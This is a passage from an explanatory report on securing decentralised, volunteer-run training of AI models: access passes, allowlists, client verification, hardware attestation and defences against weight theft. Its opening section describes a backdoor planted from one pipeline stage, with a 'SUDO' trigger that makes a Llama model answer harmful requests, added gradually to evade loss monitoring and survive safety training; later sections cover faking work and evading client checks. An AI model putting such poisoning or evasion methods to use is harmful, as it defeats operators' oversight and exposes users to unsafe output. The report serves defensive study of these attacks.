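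Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks meant to disrupt training. A backdoor is harder to catch by monitoring the loss, because it need not raise the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted one from a single middle stage of the model, whose holder sees neither the text that goes into the model nor the text that comes out. The attacker held the second of four stages of a Llama model with one billion weights while the contributors fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

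Before the shared run begins, the attacker takes a copy of the original model and trains only the second of its four stages. The training examples show the model answering harmful requests if the prompt ends with the word "SUDO" and refusing them otherwise. The attacker then subtracts the original weights from the trained ones. During the shared run, they add a tenth of this difference to their stage every 25 steps until they have added all of it.

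With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of harmful prompts. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the trigger still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. When the attacker added all the changes at the start, the same safety training erased the backdoor, so the gradual method was more durable as well as harder to notice.

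The attacker has to know the original model and which layers are in their stage. Neither is much of an obstacle, because shared runs often start from published models, and an attacker who doesn't know their stage can prepare a set of changes for each possible one. However, the experiment was small and had one machine per stage. In a run like Agora, averaging with the honest copies of the stage would dilute the changes, although the attacker could enlarge them in advance, as in the averaging example.

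Even the run with no attacker produced a model that answered about 20% of harmful prompts. Ersoy and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning may be the cause. An operator therefore can't conclude that somebody sabotaged a model just because it has become less safe. Misbehaviour that appears only after one particular word is much stronger evidence of sabotage.

### Credit for work not done

Some projects pay contributors or rank them on a public leaderboard, which gives people a reason to fake work. The easiest way to do this in a pipeline is to skip the computation and send a constant. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that sending zeros forward as intermediate results ruined the model, while sending zeros back as error signals raised the loss only slightly. A freeloader would prefer to send zeros back, because the run continues and the rewards keep coming.

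A participant can also save work by resending old results. This did serious damage in the experiment when the results were sent forward, but a bug in a client's message queue might cause the same thing without the owner knowing. In data parallelism, a participant can copy someone else's update, which Lidin and colleagues tested for. An operator can withhold a reward without deciding whether the participant was lazy or unlucky, since no useful work arrived in either case, but needs better evidence to ban or publicly accuse them.

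### Collecting every slice

Pipeline training keeps the full model from its contributors only if nobody collects all the stages. A person might try to collect them by registering several machines under different names, or by leaving and returning as a "new" participant until they have held every stage.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculate how quickly this works. Let the attacker control a fraction $p$ of the machines, and let the operator assign places at random. The model has $S$ stages with $R$ copies of each. After $T$ rounds of assignment, the chance that the attacker has held every stage is

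$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that the attacker has held one particular stage at least once. It is raised to the power $S$ because the attacker needs all $S$ stages. Suppose the attacker owns ten machines in a pool of 1,000, and the model has ten stages with ten copies each. The chance that the attacker has held all ten stages is practically zero after one round, about 1% after ten rounds, and about 94% after 50.

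An operator could confine each person to a single stage for the whole run, but only if it could recognise people who return. Long and colleagues argue that central authentication or cryptographic protection would restrict the system and add too much computation or communication. The argument about overhead is convincing for heavy cryptography but weaker for a login, which adds almost nothing to the traffic of a training run. The main difficulty with a login is ensuring that each person has only one.

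The proposed defence is to keep changing the weights so that stages collected at different times don't fit together. For example, a model might have two stages that each multiply by one number, the first by 6 and the second by 5, so an input of 1 gives 30. Multiplying the first number by 2 and dividing the second by 2 gives 12 and 2.5, and the output is still 30. Doing the same later with 3 gives 36 and about 0.83. Someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change would have 12 and about 0.83, and their model would output 10 instead of 30.

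The real system uses large random matrices instead of 2 and 3. At each change, one machine generates a matrix, multiplies its outgoing weights by it and sends the matrix to the machine at the next stage, which applies the inverse. Both machines then delete the matrix. A participant could use the matrix they had just handled to convert weights across one change, so newcomers must wait through two changes before they receive a stage.

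In a standard language model, the attacker would now need every stage within three consecutive steps. For the pool of 1,000 machines above, the chance over 50 steps falls from 94% to below 0.01%. The chance grows with time, and the same formula gives about 15% over 40 days, the length of the Agora run, with a change every 30 seconds. The formula assumes that the attacker draws new places at every step, so it overstates the risk if the operator leaves machines in their stages, as Long and colleagues recommend. The chance would also fall quickly with more stages or a smaller share for the attacker.

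The method adds little overhead. During training, with a change every 100 steps, it added 1.6% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use. When people were using a finished model and the weights changed every 30 seconds, it added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory. The method doesn't suit every training recipe. Adam, one of the most common ways of turning gradients into weight changes, keeps a record of squared gradients that the system can't convert after a change, so Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

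Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched stages. It began no better than a model with random weights, and training it to a set standard took about 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch. A thief would therefore save some computing but still need a great deal of hardware. In principle, an attacker could do better by comparing the intermediate results for the same input before and after the changes, which may let them calculate the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent.

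All these tests were simulations on a single machine. They show that the mathematics works and roughly how much computation it needs, but they involved no real network and no attackers looking for leaks in the timing of messages. The method's inventors also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous behaviour or switch the model off by withdrawing them.

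A faulty graphics card won't collect a model by accident, but an honest volunteer can look like a collector, since someone with a bad connection may leave and return many times. If the operator changes the weights, they don't have to guess which returning volunteer is a thief.

### Wrong games at Leela Zero

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attacked their own models, but one reported case from a real volunteer project is much simpler. Leela Zero, a Go-playing program, learned from volunteers' games, as KataGo does, but did not require accounts. Its successor SAI, which started from Leela Zero's code, does require them. SAI's instructions for volunteers say that people sometimes uploaded wrong data to Leela Zero, and that accounts let SAI "track and contact people" who do so "for any reason".

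A volunteer with an outdated client or an unstable graphics card could upload faulty games for weeks without knowing, and the instructions don't attribute such games to sabotage. Contacting the volunteer is the most useful thing the project can do, because they probably want to fix the problem. A saboteur can ignore the message and register again, but the project can still find the first account's games and leave them out of training.

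The accounts give only modest protection. SAI doesn't say that it vets anyone before they can upload games, and it tells volunteers to choose an unimportant password because the client sends it unencrypted. Anyone who intercepts the password could upload wrong games in somebody else's name, and the project would then contact the wrong person.

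## How do allowlists and signed passes control who joins?

SAI's volunteers all upload their games to one server, so a login on that server is enough to shut out people without accounts. A run whose machines exchange updates directly needs another way to control access, because each machine receives messages from unfamiliar addresses with no central server to filter them. One solution is to keep an allowlist and give everyone on it an access pass that the other machines can check themselves.

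Diskin and colleagues published a full design of this kind with their Bengali-language run in 2021. Pluralis used similar passes in the Agora run five years later, but had a program decide who got one.

### How a volunteer got a pass

The organisers of the Bengali run recruited 30 Bengali speakers and ten other people, who trained the model for eight days on 91 devices. Most devices took part only now and then, and volunteers could use free cloud services, which may assign a different machine each time. The organisers therefore kept a list of permitted people, because a list of permitted machines would soon have been out of date.

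A volunteer joined like this:

1. The volunteer opened an account with Hugging Face, which acted as the identity provider, and posted the username in a channel of the project's group chat.
2. An organiser added the username to the allowlist.
3. The volunteer opened the organisers' notebook, which ran the client, and entered their Hugging Face login. The client then asked the project's authorisation server for a pass.
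4. The server asked Hugging Face to confirm that the volunteer owned the account, and looked for the username on the allowlist. If either check failed, it refused the request.
5. If both succeeded, the server issued a temporary pass. Once that expired, the client could ask for another in the same way.

The pass depends on digital signatures. Each client has a private key and a matching public key, both very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but cannot produce such a signature without the private key.

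The authorisation server has a pair of keys too. It wrote the volunteer's username and public key into the pass, along with an expiry time, and signed all three together. It also sent the volunteer its own public key, for checking other people's passes, and the address of a machine already in the run to connect to.

Diskin and colleagues wanted to admit only people who cared about the finished model, but a server cannot measure that. In their launch message, the organisers asked newcomers only for a username. Any selection must have happened earlier, when the organisers recruited from a community of Bengali speakers, or when someone judged which names to add to the allowlist. The list also let the organisers credit each person's work, and they published a leaderboard at the end.

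### One request from Alice to Bob

Alice and Bob are two volunteers with valid passes, and their clients carry out all the steps automatically. When Alice's client sends a request to Bob's, it adds five items.

| What Alice adds | When Bob refuses | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Her pass | The server's signature on it is wrong, or it has expired | Outsiders writing their own passes, and former participants carrying on |
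| Bob's public key | The key is not Bob's | Someone passing on to Bob a request that Alice sent to another machine |
| The current time | It differs from Bob's clock by more than $N$ seconds | Someone recording a request and sending it again much later |
| A random number for this request only | Bob has seen the number in the last $2N$ seconds | Someone sending a recorded request again straight away |
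| Her signature on the request and the added information | It does not match the public key in her pass | Someone using a copy of her pass, or changing her request on the way |

Alice shows her pass to everyone she contacts, so it isn't a secret, but a thief who copies it can't sign requests without her private key. This is a big improvement on Ray's shared token, which works for anyone who has it.

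Signatures alone would not stop a replay, in which somebody records a genuine message and sends it again. Suppose Alice sends Bob a request containing her update for averaging. If an eavesdropper resent it ten times, Bob might count her update eleven times, because every copy would carry a valid signature. The random number lets Bob recognise the copies.

Bob can't store every number he has seen, but the time field lets him forget the old ones. Say $N$ is 60 seconds, and Alice's clock runs 60 seconds ahead of Bob's. She sends a request when his clock reads 12:00, stamped 12:01, and he accepts it. He would accept that stamp until his clock reads 12:02, so he must remember the number for 120 seconds, or $2N$. After that, the time check rejects any copy. However, an honest volunteer whose clock is badly wrong can't get a request accepted.

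Each signed request includes the recipient's key to stop dishonest participants with passes of their own from impersonating others. If Alice sends a request to a third volunteer, Carol, then Carol has a fresh message with Alice's signature that she could forward to Bob, posing as Alice. But Alice's signature covers Carol's key, so Bob can see that the message wasn't for him, and Carol can't replace the key without invalidating the signature.

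Bob's response carries his own pass, the random number from Alice's request, and his signature on the whole response. Alice rejects it in any of these cases:

- His pass is invalid or has expired, which keeps outsiders from answering.
- The signature doesn't match the key in the pass, which means that somebody else wrote or altered the response.
- The number isn't the one she sent, so the response belongs to another request. This stops an eavesdropper from answering her with an old message.
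- The public key isn't Bob's, which stops another admitted participant from answering in his place.

The response needs no time field, because Alice has only just made up the number and no older message can contain it.

Signing doesn't hide a message's contents, so these checks stop an eavesdropper from reusing or changing a message but not from reading it. The paper's experiments measured training speed and model quality but did not test attacks on the login system. The case for the protocol therefore rests on its logic, which is sound as long as the private keys stay private and the clients carry out every check.

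### Agora's automatic gatekeeper

Avraham and colleagues wanted the machines to train without a leader, but they could not accept every machine unconditionally. They put a single program, the Authorizer, in charge of admission, and Pluralis ran it. A contributor's machine contacts the Authorizer when asking to join, while waiting in a queue, and when renewing its pass.

The Authorizer has four admission checks, and the operator can turn each one on or off. The first checks that the machine is powerful enough, because one slow machine can hold back a whole stage of the pipeline. For the 2026 run, contributors needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The other three check that the machine runs an unmodified build of the client, that other machines can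 reach it, and that its owner has logged in to an account. The operator can use the account to bar one machine or everything belonging to the same identity.

The speed requirement came from calculations and simulations. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor would need 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the number format used for averaging. In simulations at 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15% of averaging attempts were incomplete, and even those exchanged nearly all their data. Failures were more common at 50 and 100 megabits per second.

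Pluralis also restricted the hardware, accepting only consumer and workstation graphics cards and one data-centre model, the L40S. The software could have used more powerful hardware, but the company wanted to test it under difficult conditions and show that it didn't depend on data centres.

Machines that pass the checks may still have to wait, because the Authorizer lets in only a limited number at a time. All the machines together maintain a directory of which machines are present, known as a distributed hash table, and they must reorganise it whenever one joins. Many joining at once could therefore disrupt the run. Directory lookups took Pluralis's own machines nine to ten times as long once contributors began to join. While they wait, newcomers download the weights they will need.

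The Authorizer also chooses each contributor's stage. A pipeline can go no faster than its slowest stage, and if contributors chose for themselves, some stages might be crowded and others nearly empty. The five stages open to contributors each held between 19.5% and 20.4% of the contributed machines throughout the run. Assigning stages also makes it harder for an attacker to get into a particular one, but the Authorizer fills gaps rather than choosing at random, so a patient attacker could wait for a gap in that stage.

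An admitted machine receives a pass much like Alice's. It lists the machine's identity and public key and the pass's expiry time, and the Authorizer signs it. When two machines connect, each shows its pass and signs the opening messages with its private key. Each can check the other's pass and signatures without contacting the Authorizer. The Bengali run's protocol sent the pass with every request, whereas here the machines show it only when they connect. This saves work, but a machine must then drop the connection when the other's pass expires. Otherwise an expelled contributor could stay in the run by never disconnecting.

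Pluralis expels a contributor by refusing to renew their pass. It can't switch off a computer it doesn't own, but the other machines will reject that computer once the pass expires. A second program, the Health Monitor, helps find offenders by checking the shared directory for machines that the Authorizer never admitted or that are working on the wrong stage. It also catches machines that forge training progress reports, and records their identities so that they can be excluded.

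### A "permissionless" run with a gatekeeper

Every contributor to the Agora run needed a pass from Pluralis, even though the paper's title includes the word "permissionless". The run's 330 contributor machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting every return. The difference of 62 is consistent with the roughly 61 machines present at any one time after the first days.

The number stayed there because Pluralis had set a limit of 60 contributor machines, which the system sometimes slightly overshot. The Authorizer received 3,334,054 requests and refused 99.98% of them, but a waiting client could send thousands of requests, so this figure overstates how selective the run was. Counted by internet address, 612 clients applied and 208 got in at least once. About one in five of those 208 succeeded at the first attempt. The median wait was 5.8 hours, and the slowest tenth waited two days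 or more.

Lack of space accounted for 89% of the refusals, and badly formed requests for 10.5%. All other causes together, including altered or outdated clients, unreachable machines and invalid logins, accounted for less than 0.5%. These figures may understate how many people tried to join with an altered client. If the Authorizer checked for a free place first, it would have recorded most of those attempts as lack of space.

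Pluralis let anyone apply. Nobody at the company had to approve applicants, and contributors didn't need to belong to a particular institution or community. In their acknowledgements, Avraham and colleagues thank 176 people or groups who ran machines, and write that many are "unknown to us personally". But Pluralis restricted the hardware, the software, the number of places and the part of the model that each contributor could hold. It admitted no outside machines for the first 5,000 training steps.

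Pluralis could keep out anyone it chose, so "permissionless" is misleading if readers take it in the sense familiar from public blockchains such as Bitcoin, where no single party can exclude a newcomer. The term is fair if it means only that no person vets the applicants.

Runs described as permissionless can also have different entry requirements. Pluralis used an Authorizer in an earlier run, Node0, which trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. According to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the company considered Node0 permissionless too, and many of its 303 active participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The Agora run would have refused those connections. Operators of an Agora run can also change the requirements partway through without restarting the Authorizer.

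### How long should a pass last?

Someone who is refused renewal can keep contributing until their current pass expires. Shorter passes therefore remove people sooner but create more work for the server. Neither Diskin and colleagues nor Avraham and colleagues say how long their passes last, so the example here is invented.

If 330 machines are in a run at once and each pass lasts 15 minutes, the server handles 1,320 renewals an hour. With one-day passes, it would handle about 14 an hour. The table also shows what an expelled machine could still do in a run at Agora's pace, with an averaging round about every 17 minutes and roughly 80 small batches a minute passing through each machine.

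| | 15-minute pass | One-day pass |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay in shutting someone out | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Average delay | 7.5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Renewals per hour | 1,320 | About 14 |
| Averaging rounds during the longest delay | 1 at most | About 86 |
| Batches processed during the longest delay | About 1,200 | About 115,000 |

The extra work is small. A server would have to process one renewal every 2.7 seconds, each requiring it to look up an account and compute a signature. Agora's Authorizer already handled around 100,000 join requests on an ordinary day, or more than 4,000 an hour. With only about 60 contributor machines connected at a time, 15-minute passes would have added about 240 renewals an hour. Each renewal takes a little more work in the Bengali run's design because it also involves Hugging Face.

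A better argument for long passes is that the server might fail. If it does, and the machines renew only at the last moment, half of them will lose their 15-minute passes within 7.5 minutes, and none will have a valid pass after 15. The run would then stop even though every training machine still worked. One-day passes would give the operator about a day to fix the server before the last machine dropped out.

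Early renewal helps with short server failures. If clients renew a 15-minute pass after ten minutes, each has at least five minutes left when the server goes down. Renewals rise from 1,320 to 1,980 an hour, which is still easy to handle. An operator who can restart the server within five minutes can then use short passes safely, but one with nobody on call overnight may prefer longer ones.

Expiry also limits an attacker's access only after the operator has decided to remove them. An attacker nobody has noticed can keep renewing their pass for weeks. Even a single averaging round is enough for a serious attack if the other machines accept updates of any size, as when the invented lab's volunteer sent −99. In urgent cases, the operator needs a faster method, such as sending every machine a list of identities to reject immediately. Machines that miss the message will still reject those identities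 once the passes expire.

### How INTELLECT-1 and Psyche chose participants

Lidin and colleagues classed INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience as allowlisted runs to contrast them with their own open run. Because they were describing competitors, their classification is worth checking against what the operators of those runs published.

Psyche is a training network built by the company Nous Research that uses a blockchain to coordinate the machines. Before the trial network opened, Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* said that the company would screen providers of computing power centrally at first and move to open admission over time, and that the trial network's computing power "will be whitelisted". This shows only what the company planned, but it agrees with what Lidin and colleagues wrote about Consilience, the large model trained on that network.

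INTELLECT-1, a training run by Prime Intellect, is harder to classify. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, the company invited "anyone" to contribute, but contributors at that stage had to go through its own platform. In *Rent & Contribute Compute*, the company told them to rent a machine with eight H100 data-centre processors there and select a ready-made software image for the run. An option to contribute their own hardware was "coming soon". Contributors who followed these instructions mostly supplied money, while the company chose the machine and its initial software.

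In the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report that 30 independent providers supplied computing power over the 42-day run, with at most 14 machines active at once. All the machines were on one virtual private network, an encrypted network that runs over the public internet, mainly because the software that exchanged the updates worked only over private network connections. Such a network also controls who can join, because a machine can't reach the others until an administrator or an automatic system lets it in. The organisers added machines only every few days, and usually paused training for 30 to 60 minutes while the new machine copied the model.

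None of these documents mentions a list of approved people. Jaghouar and colleagues thank many contributors by online nicknames, so the company may not have required real names, although it could have known them privately. Prime Intellect's own account supports the claim that the company controlled admission to INTELLECT-1, but it doesn't confirm an allowlist in the strict sense. The controls it describes apply to machines and cover where they came from, what software they started with and which network they joined.

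After the Consilience run, Nous Research announced several new Psyche runs in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, coordinated by smart contracts (programs that a blockchain's computers execute) "with no human intermediary". This doesn't determine who may join, because a smart contract can either enforce an allowlist or admit everybody. The original Psyche announcement had promised both options, with some models open to any participant and others reserved for a trusted group.

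### What if the gatekeeper fails, or abuses its position?

Agora's designers wanted to avoid depending on one central machine, but one central program, the Authorizer, decides who may join. Avraham and colleagues address this by separating admission from training. They write that the Authorizer would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure if machines had to consult it about every message. Signed passes avoid this because they let machines check each other without contacting the Authorizer.

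The Authorizer shouldn't slow training, because it handles only joining and renewals, however much data the machines exchange. An outage is more of a problem. Training can continue through a short one, but no new machines can join to replace those that leave, and eventually the passes expire. Longer-lasting passes would let the run survive a longer outage, but the operator would also take longer to expel somebody.

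Theft of the signing key would be worse than an outage. The thief could sign a pass for any identity, with any expiry date, and every machine would accept it. Short pass lifetimes would not help, because the thief could sign more passes. The operator would have to create a new key pair and get the new public key to every honest machine while those machines could not tell genuine participants from impostors. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the key in hardware that signs passes but never reveals the key, or by requiring several people's keys for each pass.

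The designers' answer doesn't address the operator's power. Pluralis could change the entry requirements or the limit on places during the run, or stop renewing somebody's pass without giving a reason. Local checking makes this power more effective, because all the honest machines automatically enforce the company's decision. Avraham and colleagues do acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed Pluralis's own machines, and they describe a system without central control as a future goal.

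Control was nominally more spread out in the Bengali run. Several organisers from Yandex and Hugging Face maintained the allowlist, and the authorisation server relied on Hugging Face to confirm identities. But this made Hugging Face both an organiser and the identity provider, and a volunteer who lost their Hugging Face account would also have lost access to the run. An identity provider with no stake in the project would be a better check on the organisers, though volunteers would still depend on it for access.

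Contributors are in a stronger position if they can leave and take the model with them. Every volunteer who trained the Bengali model had a complete copy of it. If the organisers had started expelling people unfairly, the others could have set up a new authorisation server with a new key and continued from the latest weights. Agora's contributors could not have done that, even though its software is public, because each of them held only one middle stage of the model. Splitting the model this way protects it from being copied, but it also leaves contributors with little choice but to accept the gatekeeper's decisions or stop contributing.

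## Can an operator tell what code a contributor is running?

An access pass shows that the operator admitted a machine, but not which program the machine has run since. The contributor owns the computer and can edit or replace the client at any time, even after passing every check. The operator has to rely on what the machine reports, and the program that produces the report may be the one the contributor altered. A client can still report "version 1.18.0" after its owner has rewritten the rest of its code.

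Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that in Agora, once a machine has joined, Pluralis has no privileged channel for connecting to it, querying its state or confirming that it does its work. The company sees only what the machines publish in their shared directory and the measurements they send about themselves.

### Rules that the client applies to itself

The operator cares which program a contributor runs because the client enforces many of the run's rules. In Agora, a newcomer usually starts with out-of-date weights because the download takes time. For 400 steps, its client receives the group's averages without contributing to them. For another 100 steps, it processes real batches but still doesn't contribute. The client also shuts itself down if it finds invalid values in its gradients or fails in two of the last three averaging rounds. Local rules suit a run whose operator can't control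 contributors' machines, but a contributor who deletes them can continue with out-of-date weights or a failing connection until somebody notices.

An altered client could do more than ignore the rules. When Agora's machines average their weights, each machine counts in proportion to the number of examples it has processed since the last round, and its own client keeps that count. If machine $i$ reports $w_i$ examples, its share of the average is

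$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose 20 machines hold the same stage and each has processed 100 examples, so each has a share of 5%. If one of them reports 1,900, its share becomes 1,900 / (1,900 + 19 × 100), or half. The weights it sends need not look unusual. An operator could detect this by having the programs that hand out examples keep their own count, but that would check the machine's work, not its software.

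### Version rules

The simplest measure is to refuse clients that report an old version, which KataGo does regularly. On 25 August 2026 it asked volunteers to upgrade to version 1.18.0, which corrected some of the game rules used to generate data, and three weeks later it stopped supporting anything older. The project was also switching to a new kind of model, which clients older than version 1.17.0 did not officially support. That made the rule partly self-enforcing, since a client that can't load the current model can't play games with it, whatever version it reports.

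Volunteers who compile the client themselves must use the project's "stable" branch, not "master", where developers usually collect unreleased changes. Anyone who wants to use the test server for modified clients must ask one of two developers for an account. These rules work for honest volunteers, but they can't stop someone from connecting a modified client to the main server, because a person who compiles a program can also change the version information it sends.

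A version rule also does not protect against faults in the versions it allows. On 16 May 2025, KataGo began requiring version 1.16.0 or later so that all volunteers would produce data in the same format. Nineteen days later it released version 1.16.2 and urged people still on 1.16.0 to upgrade. In 1.16.0, the model's calculations were more likely to produce infinite or undefined values, which could bias the training data or crash the program on large boards. The volunteers on 1.16.0 had followed the rule and were running genuine software, so they would all have passed even a perfect test for modified clients.

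### File fingerprints

A version number stays the same when a volunteer edits a file, so an operator can compare file fingerprints instead. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file's contents by a mathematical function called a hash function. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The operator can publish the fingerprints of the official client and compare them with those of a contributor's copy.

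Fishtest, the network on which volunteers' computers play test games for the open-source chess program Stockfish, uses such fingerprints. Its client, the "worker", can write the fingerprints of its own files into a list that the developers keep with the source code. A developer who proposes a change to the worker has to generate a new list first, and the automatic checks on the proposal stop if the fingerprints are invalid. The documented purpose is therefore to keep the project's own records consistent, for example when a developer changes a file and forgets to update the list. This works because the project runs the comparison on a machine that the developer doesn't control.

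The same comparison is much weaker on a contributor's computer, because an altered client can send the official fingerprint, which is public. The operator can rule out stored answers by sending a fresh random number and asking for a fingerprint of the number and the files together. But the contributor can still keep an untouched copy of the official files in another folder, compute the answer from those, and train with the altered files.

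Fingerprints are more dependable when volunteers use them to check the operator's software, because the person computing the fingerprint wants the true answer. A volunteer who has just downloaded the client can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one to make sure nobody tampered with the file on the way. The volunteer needs to get the published fingerprint from somewhere the attacker can't also change, and a match doesn't show that the operator's own code is safe.

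### Agora's build check

Avraham and colleagues say that the Authorizer checks that a client is unmodified, and that this protects the run against people who might corrupt gradients or poison the model. Their account of the Authorizer doesn't explain how the check works, or whether the Authorizer repeats it when a machine renews its pass.

Node0, the company's earlier run, probably checked contributors' code by comparing fingerprints of the installed code with the expected ones. Pluralis Research's *node0* advises contributors who see the message "Verification failed" to undo any local changes or start again from a clean copy. Those who have recently downloaded an update are advised to reinstall the program or rebuild its container image (a package that holds the program and the software it needs). These fixes suggest that the check fails for both edited files and outdated installations,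 as a fingerprint comparison would.

According to *Advanced*, Pluralis Research's installation guide for Agora, contributors either build the container image themselves or install three packages from source in "editable" mode, in which Python runs the code straight from a folder they can edit. The listed requirements are ordinary software, such as Python and NVIDIA's drivers, and include no special security hardware. The evidence that reaches the Authorizer therefore seems to come from software the contributor controls. If so, a skilled contributor could find the part of the public source code that answers the check and change it to give the expected answer.

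Pluralis's paper says the build check prevents malicious behaviour and makes "trustless participation" possible. Yet Pluralis Research's *Overview*, a documentation page that predates the paper, lists defence against participants who want to disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented". The company may have added the defence between publishing the two, or it may never have regarded the build check as protection against a determined attacker. The second reading fits the installation guide better.

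According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the machines in a later run, in September 2026, sent intermediate results directly to one another instead of through central programs as before. This removes a point where the operator could have watched for odd messages from an altered client, so it is now more important to know what code the clients run.

### Attestation by the hardware

A determined contributor can defeat all these measures because the contributor's own software produces the evidence. With attestation, the processor instead records which software the machine has loaded and signs the record with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

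Companies already use attestation for private inference, in which a customer sends encrypted questions to a finished model and wants proof that the provider isn't keeping them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes such services, which combine protected environments on Intel or AMD processors with a similar mode on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The operator of a training run could use the same method to check a contributor:

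1. The operator publishes the client's source code and makes the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then confirm that a published fingerprint belongs to the source code they have read.
2. When the contributor's machine starts the protected environment, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that piece runs, and adds it to a running record.
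3. The client creates a new pair of keys inside the protected environment. The operator's server sends it a random number, so that an old attestation won't work.
4. The chip signs the record, the random number and the client's new public key.
5. The server confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip from the manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the record matches the published fingerprints.
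6. The server issues an access pass for the client's new public key. The matching private key never leaves the protected environment, so the contributor can't use the pass with a different program.

The running record in the second step usually takes this form:

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$-th piece of software, $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, and $m_k$ is the record after that piece has loaded. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a single altered piece changes the final value. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't set it back to an earlier value, so an altered client can't remove its own trace.

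Protection has to cover the graphics processor as well as the main processor. Otherwise, the contributor may still be able to interfere with the calculations on the graphics card, where nearly all the training happens.

Miller also describes public logs that store attestations over time, so auditors can later determine what ran on a given day. After discovering a bug like KataGo's, a training project could use such a log to find out which contributions came from the faulty version.

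### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. If the approved software has a security hole, the attestation will still be valid while an attacker exploits it. This happened in November 2026 at NEAR AI, a private inference provider. One of the programs it ran inside the protected environment had a function for updating model weights that turned incoming data back into running code, as an unrestricted pickle loader does. The function was meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. An attacker reached the function through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code inside the protected environment between 6 and 8 November.

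Outside reviewers had come close to preventing this. Teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had pointed out the missing password in August but overlooked both of the bugs that the attacker combined. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews of another provider, Venice, one of them Miller's own, similarly failed to catch a weakness in the encryption. Publishing source code and fingerprints lets people look for faults but doesn't ensure that anyone will find them.

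Attestation also does nothing unless someone requires it. At a third provider, Phala, attackers broke into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment, then got into a server running in a bypass mode intended for developers. Miller believes the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. The server in a training run must therefore refuse every machine without a valid attestation, including the operator's own test machines.

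Even a client with no faults will train on whatever data it receives. In Agora the examples come from the run's own programs, so a contributor has little chance to tamper with them. In the lab with 50 volunteers, or in a federation of hospitals, participants may supply the data themselves, and an approved client will turn poisoned data into a poisoned update. Attestation also does not show that a graphics card does its arithmetic correctly.

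Physical attacks are a more serious problem for volunteer runs, because contributors keep the machines at home. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which places a small device between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered signing keys from Intel hardware. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that the machine isn't running. The researchers also broke protections on AMD processors and bypassed attestation for NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. The manufacturers do repair flaws that can be exploited with software alone. AMD, for example, issued fixes for a flaw, disclosed in January 2026, that let whoever controls a server tamper with its protected programs.

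The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud company, which can control physical access to its machines, but it offers little reassurance to the operator of a volunteer run, where the most likely attacker is the machine's owner.

Most volunteers couldn't provide this kind of attestation. NVIDIA offers the necessary mode on data-centre processors such as the H100 and B200, but not on its GeForce gaming cards. Many home computers have a security chip, a TPM, that can sign a record of what loaded at start-up. But that record doesn't cover the work on the graphics card, and the chip doesn't stop the owner from changing a program in memory afterwards. If Pluralis had required full attestation, it would have excluded most of the people Agora was built for. Covenant-72B is a better candidate for full attestation because its participants already needed B200 processors.

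### Matching the check to the problem

| Problem | Version rule | Fingerprint reported by the client | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forgot to update | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Volunteer edited a file and forgot | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Contributor alters the client and hides it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, unless the contributor defeats the hardware |
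| Official client has a bug | Helps only once the operator retires that version | Same | Same |
| Graphics card makes errors | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Contributor supplies bad data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

For the lab with 50 volunteers, a version rule and file fingerprints are worth having. They take almost no effort, and far more volunteers will forget an update than attempt sabotage. When a check fails, the lab should explain how to fix the problem, as Pluralis did for Node0. It shouldn't treat the failure as a sign of malice, because a competent saboteur would pass the check.

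An operator whose contributors all rent data-centre machines can reasonably demand attestation too. Those contributors have the right hardware, and someone who rents a server in a locked building can't easily attach a device to its memory. The company that owns the building still could, so the operator would rely on that company as well as the chip's manufacturer.

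## Who may submit training code, and who approves it?

Attestation can show that a contributor is running the approved client, but somebody first has to decide which code to approve. This is manageable when the operator's own developers write a single client and release a new version every few weeks. It is much harder when dozens of people want to run their own programs on machines they don't own, because every new program is a new risk to the machines' owners. Volunteer networks that have faced this problem for years separate permission to submit code from permission to lend a machine.

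### Chess engines on volunteers' computers

Developers improve chess engines, the programs that choose moves, largely by trial and error. They make a small change, play the new version against the old one over many games, and keep the change if the new version wins more often. Volunteers lend computers for these games. Their machines receive a different version of the engine for each test, and a developer may have written it the same day.

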